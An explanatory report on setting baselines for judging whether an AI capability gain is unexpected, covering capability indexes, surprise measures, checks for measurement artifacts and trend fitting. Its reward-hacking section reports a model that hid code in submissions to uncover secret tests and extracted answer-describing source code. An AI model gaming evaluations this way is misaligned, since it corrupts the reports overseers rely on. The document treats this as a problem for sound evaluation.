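# Baselines for judging an AI capability gain unexpected

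## What it means for a gain in AI capability to be unexpected

A capability gain is an increase in what an AI model or system can do, as seen in tests or in use. Gains are routine because developers release new models several times a year, and most of them can do more than the models they replace. A gain is unexpected if it exceeds what somebody had predicted before the result came in. The difference matters in AI governance because some proposals would have governments warn one another about dangerous developments in AI, and if a government warned about every new model, the others would soon ignore its warnings.

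Suppose a company releases a model that scores far higher than its last one. An official has the results and must decide, perhaps within days, whether this is the kind of surprise that other states should hear about. Existing proposals give the official little help. Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* recommends a dedicated line between Washington and Beijing, and its examples are a malfunction, a theft of model weights, and a cyberattack. Unlike these events, a capability gain is a matter of degree. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, an article from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, comes closer. It describes a possible international reference band for systems that took roughly 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ arithmetic operations to train and that have capabilities "well beyond the prior state of the art", but this leaves open how far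 "well beyond" is. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, find the same gap for harms that are always present at some level, such as non-consensual deepfakes. They write that somebody still has to define the acceptable baseline and the amount of change that should trigger escalation.

### What an expectation consists of

Whether a model's score is unexpected depends on both the score and the expectation it is compared with. *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) gives the example of a person who opens the curtains and sees fresh snow after a forecast of a warm and sunny morning. That person is surprised, but a neighbour who read a better forecast is not, though both see the same snow.

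A baseline is an expectation stated clearly enough to compare with a result. The comparison requires knowing who held the expectation, when they fixed it, what they knew at the time, and what quantity they were predicting.

Whether a gain is unexpected depends on whose expectations are used, because knowledge of AI is very unevenly spread. Private companies hold most of the useful data on what AI models can do (Chatham House, 2026). A developer that has watched a model train for months and a foreign ministry that reads the press will have different expectations about the same release, even if both are careful.

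The date matters for two reasons. People who see a result tend to remember having expected it, so an expectation that nobody wrote down beforehand is very weak evidence. Also, the best models keep improving, so a prediction about "the best model" has to specify a date.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis by more than 100 experts, sets the most demanding standard for what the holder of an expectation knew. It defines emergent capabilities as ones that arise unexpectedly in training and are hard to predict "even with full information about the training setup". Such a gain would surprise even the best-informed observer. Many of the surprises that reach an official will be milder, because somebody already knew what others did not.

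The quantity is the easiest of the four to overlook. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated the general ability of 179 models and then checked how well it predicted their scores on particular tests. Several of Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a coding test and worse on one that involved images. A forecast of a model's general ability can therefore be right even if the model far exceeds expectations at a particular task, such as finding flaws in software.

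### The tests behind the numbers

Most baselines are predictions of test results. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare models. The frontier is the best performance any model has reached by a given date. The public frontier counts only models that developers have released or disclosed, so it may lag behind the best models companies have kept private.

Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full ability, through better prompts, tools, further training or more computing power at run time. Scaffolding is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. Bengio and colleagues define capabilities as what a system can do, and how competently, "in specific conditions". The conditions matter because, as Ho and colleagues note, benchmark scores often depend heavily on the prompt, the scaffold and the computing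 power that the tester allows. If a forecaster had in mind a model with no tools and one attempt at each task, a score from the same model with a web browser and a hundred attempts does not show that the forecast was wrong.

People often cite two summary figures in arguments about AI progress, the time horizon and the capability index. The time horizon, which the evaluation organisation METR publishes, is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a given success rate, usually 50%. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours. A capability index is a single score estimated statistically from many benchmarks.

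Researchers build an index because a single benchmark has a floor and a ceiling, and a large gain below the floor or above the ceiling does not show up in the scores. Ho and colleagues point out that GPT-2 and the GPT model before it would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much more capable. Similarly, two strong recent models would both get nearly full marks on an old, easy benchmark.

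### How a capability index works

The main public index is the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, from the research organisation Epoch AI, which combines 41 benchmarks. The mathematics behind it is item response theory. Psychologists developed the theory, as Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science* recounts, to separate a person's ability from the difficulty of the test. With it an examiner can compare students who sat different exams. The central formula is short:

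P(the model solves the task) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here θ is the model's ability and b is the task's difficulty, measured on the same scale. Epoch AI compares this to chess, where both players and puzzles can have ratings. The function σ is the logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. When ability equals difficulty, the bracket is zero and the probability is 50%. The slope a sets how quickly the probability climbs as ability passes difficulty.

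In the textbook version of the theory, a task is a single question. The index applies the same formula to a model's average score on a whole benchmark, because results for individual questions are often unavailable. A computer then searches for the combination of abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduces the observed scores. This works even when two models have no benchmark in common, provided that scores from enough other models link the benchmarks.

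A benchmark's slope can mislead anyone who looks at only that benchmark. Epoch AI gives the example of WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which have the same difficulty of 145.4 index points but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. When a model's ability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. The same gain would look extraordinary to an official who saw only the ARC-AGI results, but like a decent improvement to one who saw only the WeirdML results.

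Epoch AI set the index's scale by assigning Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful. When the index launched, Epoch found that a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon. Epoch refits the whole index as new results arrive, so a model's score can shift slightly even if nobody has retested it. A baseline should therefore come from the same version of the index as the result compared with it.

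Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, raises a deeper objection to measuring jumps in this way. The spacing of the scale comes from the choice of σ, which the statistician makes by convention. Other S-shaped curves fit benchmark data about as well and would space the models differently. Lewis considers that problem fairly minor, since index scores correlate at about 0.97 with a plain ranking of the models, and worries more about the assumption that every benchmark follows a curve of the same shape, apart from shifting and stretching. Without that assumption, only the order of the models is secure, not the size of the gaps between them. This objection seems right, though an index can still be useful for judging surprise. It means that a jump of 8 points and a jump of 7 should not lead to different decisions, and it is a reason to prefer measures of surprise that depend less on the spacing.

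### Three measures of surprise

The surprise of a capability gain is the difference between the observed result and the baseline, relative to the baseline's uncertainty. People express this surprise in three main ways.

A statistician would usually count standard deviations:

z = (observed score − predicted score) / s

Here s is the standard deviation of the prediction, roughly the typical size of its errors. A miss of 6 points is 3 standard deviations if predictions of this kind usually err by 2 points, but only 1.2 if they usually err by 5. Dividing by s makes the same miss count for more when the person held the expectation with more confidence, an idea that Modirshanechi and colleagues single out among the 18 mathematical definitions of surprise they compared.

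Months ahead of trend are easier to explain to a minister:

months ahead = (observed score − trend score on that date) / monthly rise of the trend

If an index rises 12 points a year, a model 3 points above the trend line is 3 months ahead. This calculation needs a scale on which progress is roughly a straight line. Time horizons grow by doubling, so Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* first takes their logarithm. If horizons double every 5 months and the trend stands at 4 hours, a model that manages 16 hours is two doublings, or 10 months, ahead. Measuring a lead in months leaves out the uncertainty. A 3-month lead is remarkable if models have always landed close to the line, but ordinary if they have always scattered widely around it.

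The remaining measure is the probability that the forecast had given to a result at least this high. It is related to Shannon surprise, which *Balancing New Against Old Information* (2016) defines as the negative logarithm of the probability that an observer's model of the world gave to the observation. On a continuous scale, the probability of any exact score is close to zero under every forecast, so it makes more sense to use the probability of that score or anything higher. When the forecast has the usual bell shape, this probability and the count of standard deviations are equivalent. A result at least one standard deviation above the prediction had a 16% chance, at least two had 2.3%, and at least three had about 0.1%. Many forecasts are lopsided, with more room for error on one side, and for those the probability is the better guide. It also largely avoids Lewis's objection, because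 changing the scale in any way that keeps the order of the scores leaves the set of results "at least this high" the same. However, it requires a forecaster who stated a range or a set of probabilities, and many people who make predictions about AI give only a single number.

All three measures differ from how much someone learns from a result. A government that knows almost nothing about a rival's models might expect the rival's next score to be anywhere from 120 to 180. It would learn a great deal from a score of 160, but it couldn't call that score unexpected, because 160 was well within the range it thought possible. The worse a government's information, the less often it can call a result unexpected.

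### One score and five baselines

Whether a gain counts as unexpected depends heavily on the choice of baseline, as an invented example shows. A new model scores 160 on an index whose frontier rises 15 points a year, or 1.25 points a month. Five parties had expectations that were recorded or that an analyst can reconstruct.

| Baseline | Expectation | Result of 160 compared with it |
|---|---|---|
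| Public trend | 155 on the release date | 5 points above, or 4 months ahead |
| Developer's own forecast | 159, plus or minus 3 | 1 point above and inside the range: no surprise |
| Previous model | 152, with a usual step of 4 | A step of 8, double the usual |
| Outside forecasters | 90% range of 150 to 158 | Outside the range |
| Rival state's estimate | 150 | 10 points above, or 8 months ahead |

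If the developer's "plus or minus 3" is one standard deviation, the result was a third of a standard deviation above the forecast, and the developer had in effect given a 37% chance to a score of 160 or more. If it is a 90% range, the chance was 29%. The result isn't surprising in either case. With a narrower range, though, the answer could depend on which meaning was intended, and people who write "plus or minus" often don't specify.

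The outside forecasters' bell-shaped forecast, with a 90% range of 150 to 158, has its centre at 154 and a standard deviation of about 2.4. The score of 160 is about 2.5 standard deviations above the centre, so the forecasters gave a score at least that high a chance of roughly 0.7%. This calculation treats the score as exact. Suppose instead that the tests leave a 90% range of 157 to 163, about the width that Epoch AI gives for recent frontier models, and that the forecasters were predicting true ability, not the published score. The standard deviation of the gap between forecast and score then grows to about 3 points, and the chance rises to between 2% and 3%. The result is still surprising, but an official would be unwise to tell another government that it was a one-in-150 event.

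The trend row gives months but no probability, because nobody has stated how widely models scatter around the line. If the typical scatter is 2.5 points, a model should land at least 5 points above the line about one time in 44. If it is 5 points, that should happen about one time in six. The comparison with the previous model leaves out the time between releases. At 15 points a year, the frontier climbs 8 points in a little over six months, so a double step of that size would be ordinary progress for a developer that waited that long.

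The gain was unexpected, in varying degrees, to everyone in the table except the developer. The developer's forecast of 159 was 4 points above the public trend, so the company had reason to think, before release, that its model would be about three months ahead of that trend. A notification rule based on the public trend might well require a warning here, which the developer could have given in advance, but a rule based on the developer's own surprise would not.

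The rival state's figure of 8 months is the most alarming in the table and the most misleading, because only 4 of those months come from the new model. The rival was already 4 months behind the published trend, since it expected 150 on a date when the trend stood at 155.

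## Checking that the jump is real and not an artifact of measurement

The comparisons above largely assumed that the new model's score of 160 was accurate, but scores can rise for reasons that have little to do with a model's abilities. The test may have been short, its questions may have leaked, or the testers may have given the new model better tools than the old one. Officials should check for these problems before they apply any baseline, because an error in the score affects every comparison. On an index that rises 1.25 points a month, a score 5 points too high adds 4 months to a model's apparent lead, no matter how accurate the trend estimate is.

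The checks below are ordered from least to most effort. The first three mostly require published results and a description of the test, the next three require the model's individual answers, and the last requires running the test again.

### The scoring rule

Wei, Tay and colleagues (*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, 2022) call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and they concluded that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models. Arithmetic is a well-known example. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, compared models of different sizes on simple sums. Accuracy jumped between the second-largest model, which had 13 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), and the largest, which had 175 billion.

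Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps come from the scoring rule. A common rule is exact match, which gives credit only if the whole answer is right. Language models write in tokens, which are short pieces of text. If an answer needs 10 correct tokens, and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of an exact match is p¹⁰.

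| Accuracy per token | Chance that all 10 tokens are right |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 |
| 0.60 | 0.006 |
| 0.70 | 0.03 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 |

If each row is a new model, a tester with 100 questions would see about zero, one and three right answers from the first three models, and might well decide that the ability was absent. The next two models would get about 11 and 35 right, although each was only 10 points better per token than the one before. The last model would be only 5 points better per token but would get about 25 more answers right.

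Pass marks can also make steady improvement look like a sudden jump. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives an example in which a model's underlying score rises steadily with the logarithm of its scale, but the benchmark reports only whether that score is above a threshold. The published result therefore goes from 0 to 1 in a single step.

When Schaeffer and colleagues plotted the same abilities with smoother measures, most of the jumps became gradual. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) notes that they accepted that some real discontinuities might exist, and offers examples from small models whose output changed abruptly on several continuous measures at once.

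Other researchers have found jumps that remain when the measure changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested checkpoints (copies of a model saved partway through training) on two multiple-choice exams. It scored them by accuracy, the probability the model assigned to the right answer, and the Brier score, which measures the error in the model's probabilities. All three improved sharply once the training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, fell below a certain level. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists several tasks on which performance still jumps, including modular arithmetic and French-English translation.

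The survey also criticizes how Schaeffer and colleagues decided what counts as a jump. Suppose four models of increasing size score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The emergence score is the total rise (85 points) divided by the median step (10 points), or 8.5. That is below Schaeffer and colleagues' cut-off, yet most people would call the last step a jump.

Both sides are probably right about some abilities. For an official, though, the dispute matters less than it may appear, because the concern is often whether a model can complete a whole task. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) makes the related point that choosing a metric partly means deciding what counts as mastering a task. A cyberattack with ten steps fails if any step fails. If a model's success rate on each step rises from 0.80 to 0.95, its chance of completing the attack rises from about one in nine to three in five. That increase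 in danger is real even though the improvement per step was smooth.

A smooth measure, such as partial credit or the share of steps completed, helps to show whether anyone could have predicted the gain. The official should ask for results on such a measure for the new model and several earlier ones. If the jump disappears, the new model is still as capable as its exact-match score suggests, but someone who had tracked the smooth measure could have predicted the gain.

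A jump in time horizon can also overstate a model's improvement. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on 228 software tasks. They found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. A jump from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than a jump from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold. The best models passed the 2-to-30-minute range some time ago, but a model from a weaker developer could still cross it and appear to have improved dramatically.

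### Sampling noise

A benchmark contains only some of the tasks that its designers could have chosen, and a different selection would have given a different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random draw from a much larger pool. If a model solves a share p of n independent tasks, the standard error of its score is

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

With 100 tasks and a score of 50%, the standard error is 5 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, so it runs from about 40% to 60%.

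A comparison of two models has to allow for the noise in both scores. If each has a standard error of 5 points, the difference between them has one of √(5² + 5²), or about 7.1 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives roughly 14 points, which is how far apart the models must be before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. An official who reads that a new model scored 60% and its predecessor 50%, on 100 tasks each, has not yet learned that the new model is better. (Even the 14-point rule will give false alarms if somebody applies it to dozens of tests.)

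Miller's main advice for such cases is to use a paired comparison, which compares the two models task by task. Suppose the new model solved 60 of 100 tasks and the old model solved 50 of the same 100. If the new model solved 12 tasks that the old one failed and failed 2 that the old one solved, the standard error of the difference is 3.6 points. The 10-point gain is then 2.8 standard errors, which is hard to attribute to chance. But if those counts were 30 and 20, the standard error would be 7 points and the same gain could easily be chance.

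Pairing helps because models tend to find the same tasks hard. Miller's general formula is

paired standard error = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × SE_A × SE_B × r)

where SE_A and SE_B are the two models' standard errors and r is the correlation between their scores on individual tasks. With r at 0.5, the gap that the models need falls from 14 points to about 10. The calculation requires task-level results, which developers seldom publish, so an official may have to ask for them.

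Clustering has the opposite effect and makes the standard error larger. Many tests contain groups of related questions, and a model that gets one right will probably get the others right too. The reading test DROP has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. When Miller accounted for this, the standard error roughly tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. METR's 228 tasks likewise belong to only 79 families. Their standard error at a 50% success rate is somewhere between 3.3 points, if all the tasks are independent, and 5.6 points, if a model always passes or fails all the tasks in a family together.

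Running each task several times removes only part of the noise. In one of Miller's examples, where the chance of success is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across tasks, two attempts at each task cut the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and four cut it by half. More attempts can never cut it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. So more attempts give new information mainly about the remaining third.

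*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports Messing's 2026 finding that typical published error bars are 40% to 60% too small. If so, the true standard error is 1.7 to 2.5 times the reported one, and the 14-point requirement rises to between 23 and 35 points. A simple safeguard is to test one model twice under the same conditions. *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for calculating error bars, points out that two runs of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models.

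Time horizons are noisier than most people who cite them seem to realise. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In a note on the limits of the method, METR (2026) said errors have usually been about a factor of two in each direction. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise, because the same tasks affect all of them, but METR still sees little point in asking whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

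Some important evaluations are too small for this kind of arithmetic. METR (2026) tested the capabilities of Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks over ten working days. If each task were scored pass or fail, a 50% pass rate would have a standard error of 22 percentage points. With so few tasks, the evidence has to come from how well the model did within each one, for example how much it sped up the training of a small language model, and from expert judgement about what that performance means.

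### Too few hard tasks

A test is saturated once the best models score close to its ceiling. Saturation shows in estimates that have a very high upper limit or that testers give only as "at least" some figure.

Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, reached that point in the spring of 2026. Tokenfeed's *The benchmarks have blinked first* reports that METR tested an early version in March and estimated a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR added the model to its public chart on May 8 and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its tasks.

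The interval is so wide because METR had almost no tasks longer than Mythos Preview's horizon. METR fits a curve to show how a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and the horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. A weak model has many tasks on both sides of that length, but only five of the 228 tasks were above the measuring limit. Each of those five accounts for 20 percentage points of the success rate at that length, so a lucky run or a broken task can change the estimate a lot.

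METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, was about 12 hours. That is well inside the interval for Mythos Preview, so the two horizons do not by themselves establish a jump. Other evidence did point to one. *Over eight months of progress in two*, a post on the forum LessWrong, converted the gain in the Epoch Capabilities Index between the two models into 2.86 doublings of the time horizon. Starting from 12 hours, this gives about 87 hours, more than five times METR's "at least 16". The conversion is a good reason to suspect a large jump, but it gives a poor estimate of the jump's size because it assumes that the old relationship between the index and the time horizon still holds at lengths where nobody had measured it.

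Harder tasks are the obvious remedy, but they cost a lot. METR measures the length of its tasks by timing skilled people on them. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

METR extended its tests in an update on November 20, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose title also describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure". The update covers abilities that matter for automating AI research, and it added much longer tasks so that METR could measure the best models again. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, and horizons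 are still doubling every few months.

The update also added open-ended tasks, where progress is much harder to express as a number. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers judged them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the researchers found none of the designs useful, but that newer models such as Opus 5.5 had risen from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar". An official can't divide the gap between those grades by a monthly rate of progress, so they can say that a model moved up a grade sooner than expected on such tasks, but not that it is 5 months ahead.

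Results also can't be compared directly across different sets of tasks. Many estimates shifted when METR moved to a larger task suite and new testing software in January 2026 (METR, 2026). GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's estimated time horizon is about 4 hours on the new suite and 2.9 on the old one. A reader who took the predecessor's horizon from the old chart and the new model's from the new chart would see progress that never happened. The comparison needs scores for both models from the same version.

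The lengths of long tasks are also often guesses. Nguyen and Fithian note that experts estimated the human time for 29% of METR's tasks because METR had no valid timings from people who did them. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), found that a systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual spread between people, would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that affects every task equally moves all the models together, but an error in the long tasks alone could create a false jump, since only the strongest models' horizons depend on those tasks. In its note on limitations, METR acknowledges that most of the longer tasks lack human timings and that it could therefore have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025.

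### Leaked test items

Contamination happens when test questions or their answers end up in a model's training data. The model can then recall an answer it could not have worked out.

The effect of leaked test tasks is easy to underestimate. Suppose an old and a new model can each solve the same 50 of 100 tasks. Then 20 of the tasks leak into the new model's training data, including 10 it couldn't otherwise solve. If it now gets all 20 right, its score rises to 60%. The leak doesn't show up in the error bars. The new model solves 10 tasks that the old one failed and fails none that the old one solved, so a paired comparison puts the gain at 3.3 standard errors, which would normally count as strong evidence of a real improvement.

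A developer can check for memorisation by searching its training data for the test questions. The GPT-3 paper searched for its three-digit arithmetic problems in two forms, one with a plus sign and one with the word "plus", and found almost none. This made memorisation an unlikely explanation for the jump. But such a search finds only the wordings someone thought to look for, and outsiders can rarely run one because they do not have the data.

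Outsiders can compare a model's gains on old and new questions. If it gained 15 points on questions that have been on the internet for years and 3 points on equally hard questions that nobody has published, the likely reason is that the old questions leaked into its training data. Rewording the old questions, or changing the numbers in them, is a similar check that takes less work. METR keeps some of its tasks private and will run them only through providers that agree not to store the data.

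It also helps to look at how models perform on real work that wasn't designed as a benchmark. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two models at the top of its capability index. This doesn't prove leakage, because real work differs from benchmarks in many ways. But an official should hesitate before warning another government about a jump in test scores that doesn't show up in anything people use the model for.

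### Reward hacking

Models sometimes get credit for a task without doing it. They may find the file with the answers or alter the program that scores the task. Researchers call this reward hacking, and METR often calls it cheating.

In 2026, the problem became serious enough to spoil METR's time-horizon measurement of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests before its release, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic scaffold (METR, 2026). In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer. METR said that the measured time horizon depended heavily on how it detected and treated these attempts.

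How a tester scores cheating can change the result considerably. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts, of which 50 are honest successes, 20 are cheats and 30 are failures. Its score is 70% if the tester counts the cheats as successes, 50% if the tester counts them as failures, and 62.5% if the tester excludes them. None of these is clearly right, since a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly. The official should ask for the score under each treatment and be wary if the jump appears under only one.

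METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag runs that may involve cheating, and people then review those runs. This process catches only the cheating that reviewers recognise, so the true rate may be higher. The test's prompts can also affect how often a model cheats, so a difference between two models might partly reflect their instructions.

If a model cheats on a programming test, its score may be worthless as a measure of programming ability. But the cheating can be evidence of a capability, particularly if the model had to find and exploit a flaw that the testers missed. An official who excludes those attempts from the score should still send them to whoever is assessing the model's hacking ability.

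### Grading errors

Even when a model does the work honestly, its score may be wrong. Some tasks have incorrect answer keys or instructions that make success impossible. METR's note on limitations gives an extreme example. If 2% of a benchmark's tasks are broken, no model can score above 98%, and the measured length of task that a model can complete 99% of the time would be zero for every model.

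Errors that stay the same from model to model mostly raise or lower every model's score, so a false jump requires an error that changes between one model and the next. For instance, testers may repair broken tasks before testing the new model and forget to score the old model again.

When another AI model grades a test, a new model can score higher by writing more persuasively, even if it is right no more often. Suppose the grader accepts every right answer and 10% of wrong ones. A model that is right half the time will score 55%. If its successor is also right half the time, but writes more persuasively and gets 30% of its wrong answers accepted, the successor will score 65%. Human markers can detect this by checking a random sample of answers without the models' names. If the fault is present, they will overturn more of the new model's passes than the old model's.

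Statistical analysis can also introduce errors after the answers have been marked. In March 2026 METR corrected an error in how it fitted its curves, which lowered its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from 14.5 hours in February to about 12 hours, though the model had not changed. An official should check whether a surprising figure is the first one published and whether anyone else has reproduced it from the raw results.

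### Changes in how the testers ran the model

A test harness is the software that runs a test, including the scaffold around the model and the limits on its time and tokens. Developers and testers keep improving their harnesses, so they often test a new model under better conditions than they tested the old one.

Tools alone can account for a large gain. In *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025), adding a calculator or code execution raised accuracy by 2 to 30 points. The token budget can matter as much on long tasks, where a model that runs out of tokens fails regardless of its ability, so METR checks whether each model had enough tokens.

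Many models also have an effort setting, which controls how much they reason before they answer. More effort does not always improve accuracy. On the basic mathematics in that study, GPT-5 and two other OpenAI models were most accurate at the low setting, and higher settings only used more tokens. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning used 16 times as many tokens as the ordinary Phi-4 but scored 72% against 79%. The effect of effort or tools therefore depends too much on the model and the task for any standard correction to work.

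The reliable check is to rerun the old model in the new harness, with the same tools, budget and number of attempts. Suppose the old model scored 50% last year and the new one scores 65% today. If the old model scores 60% in today's harness, only 5 of the 15 points come from the new model, and the other 10 come from better elicitation. Gains from elicitation can be just as dangerous, but they call for a different comparison because they were possible before the new model existed.

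METR says a full time horizon evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, mostly because software breaks and people have to review suspicious runs. An official who must decide within days, without time to rerun everything, can do the first three checks alone and ask the developer for task-level results, a sample of transcripts and the old model's score in the new harness. A gain that fails a check may still be real, but its size is unknown until somebody repairs the measurement, and any message to another government should say so.

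| Check | Sign of a fault |
|---|---|
| Scoring rule | The jump disappears with partial credit or another smooth measure |
| Sampling noise | The gap is under about two standard errors, after pairing and clustering |
| Hard tasks | The new model passes nearly everything, or its score is an "at least" |
| Leaked items | The gain is much smaller on unpublished or reworded questions |
| Reward hacking | The size of the jump depends on how testers count cheating |
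| Grading | Human markers overturn more of the new model's passes than the old model's |
| Harness, budget and effort | The old model also improves when it gets the new conditions |

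## Measuring a gain against the public trend

Once a score has passed these checks, the easiest baseline to compare it with is the trend in public test results. Anyone can calculate that trend without a developer's help, and the result is expressed in months. The calculation involves several choices, each of which can change the result by months.

### From past scores to months ahead

The analyst first needs an index that covers the ability the official is worried about. Past progress on the index should follow a roughly straight line, and its hardest tasks should still be too hard for the new model. A general index usually includes data from more models than an index for one field, but it can miss a jump confined to that field.

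The next choice is which models to include in the trend. Epoch AI and METR have usually included only models that scored higher than every earlier release. The main alternative is to include all major named releases, which gives a lower line. Suppose the typical release is 4 points below the record at the time. A new model 5 points above the record line is then 9 points above the line for all releases. At 1.25 points a month, it is 4 months ahead of the record line and about 7 months ahead of the line for all releases. An official should therefore compare a record-breaking model with earlier record-breakers.

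The choice of which of a single developer's models to include can also matter. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), dprkay redrew a chart of Anthropic's internal capability index from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), first with only the public models and then with only the Opus models, to see which explanations each version fitted. Gaps in the data also affect which models count as record-setters. METR warns readers not to treat its chart as a complete list of the most capable models, and it had published no time horizon for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7.

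Before seeing the new score, the analyst should then fix the fitting window, the range of release dates used to fit the line. Someone who already knows the score can easily pick a window that makes it look ordinary or alarming, perhaps without meaning to.

With those choices made, the analyst fits the line by least squares, which minimises the total squared distance between the scores and the line:

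monthly rise = Σ(t − t̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(t − t̄)²

Here t is a model's release date in months, y is its score, and t̄ and ȳ are their averages. The line passes through the point (t̄, ȳ).

A prediction interval gives the range in which a new model should land if nothing has changed. Its width depends on the standard error of the prediction:

standard error = s × √(1 + 1/n + (t₀ − t̄)² / Σ(t − t̄)²)

In this formula, s is the typical scatter of past models around the line, n is the number of past models, and t₀ is the new model's release date. The 1 accounts for the new model's own scatter, the 1/n for uncertainty in the line's height, and the last term for uncertainty in its slope. The last term grows as the new release date gets further from the middle of the data.

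The invented model from earlier scored 160 when the trend stood at 155. In this example, the trend line is fitted to eight record-setters released three months apart, with a scatter of 2.5 points, and the last of them came out three months before the new model. The standard error is 2.5 × √(1 + 0.125 + 0.48), or about 3.2 points. With only eight models, statistical tables give a multiplier of 1.94 for a 90% interval, so the interval is 155 plus or minus 6.2, or roughly 149 to 161.

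The score of 160 is inside this range. The earlier chance of one in 44 assumed that the line was known exactly. The line is estimated from only eight points, and accounting for that uncertainty raises the chance of a score this high to about one in 12.

The last step converts the excess into months. The lead is still 4 months, but the prediction interval runs from 1 month behind to 9 months ahead. The monthly rise is also uncertain. Ho and colleagues estimated that the frontier rose 0.55 units a year on their original scale, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. A model 0.2 units above that line is 4.4 months ahead at the central rate, 5.3 months at the slowest rate in the interval, and 3.6 months at the fastest.

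Small departures from the procedure can change these figures a lot. If the analyst uses only the last four models because older ones seem out of date, the 90% interval widens to plus or minus 11.5 points, or 9 months each way. If the analyst includes the new model in the fit, the line moves up towards that model, and the model's lead shrinks from 4 months to a little over 2.

### METR's doubling time

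The best-known public trend is METR's chart of time horizons, where the slope of the line gives the doubling time. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), estimated that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It also noted that progress might have sped up in 2024 to a doubling every three to five months, but *METR Time Horizons* points out that only six data points supported that.

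Later estimates of the doubling time depend heavily on the period they cover. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) looked at the years separately and found faster doubling in each. When METR moved to its larger task suite in January 2026, the doubling time for the whole period since 2019 was still 196 days, although the points fitted a straight line slightly less well. METR's fit for the period after 2023 is much steeper, with a doubling time of 129 days (95% interval 104 to 158), according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which is based on METR's data file as read in October 2026.

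| Models in the fit | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 (original paper) | About 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| 2024 only (ryan_greenblatt) | 185 days | 3.9-fold |
| 2025, up to August (ryan_greenblatt) | 135 days | 6.5-fold |
| 2019 to the January 2026 update (METR) | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| After 2023, current fit (METR, via Metavert) | 129 days | 7.1-fold |

The doubling times of 196 and 129 days both come from METR, and neither is a mistake. A model two doublings above the trend is 13 months ahead at the slower rate and 8.5 months ahead at the faster one. For a model released today, the faster rate is the better baseline because the slower one averages in years when progress was slower.

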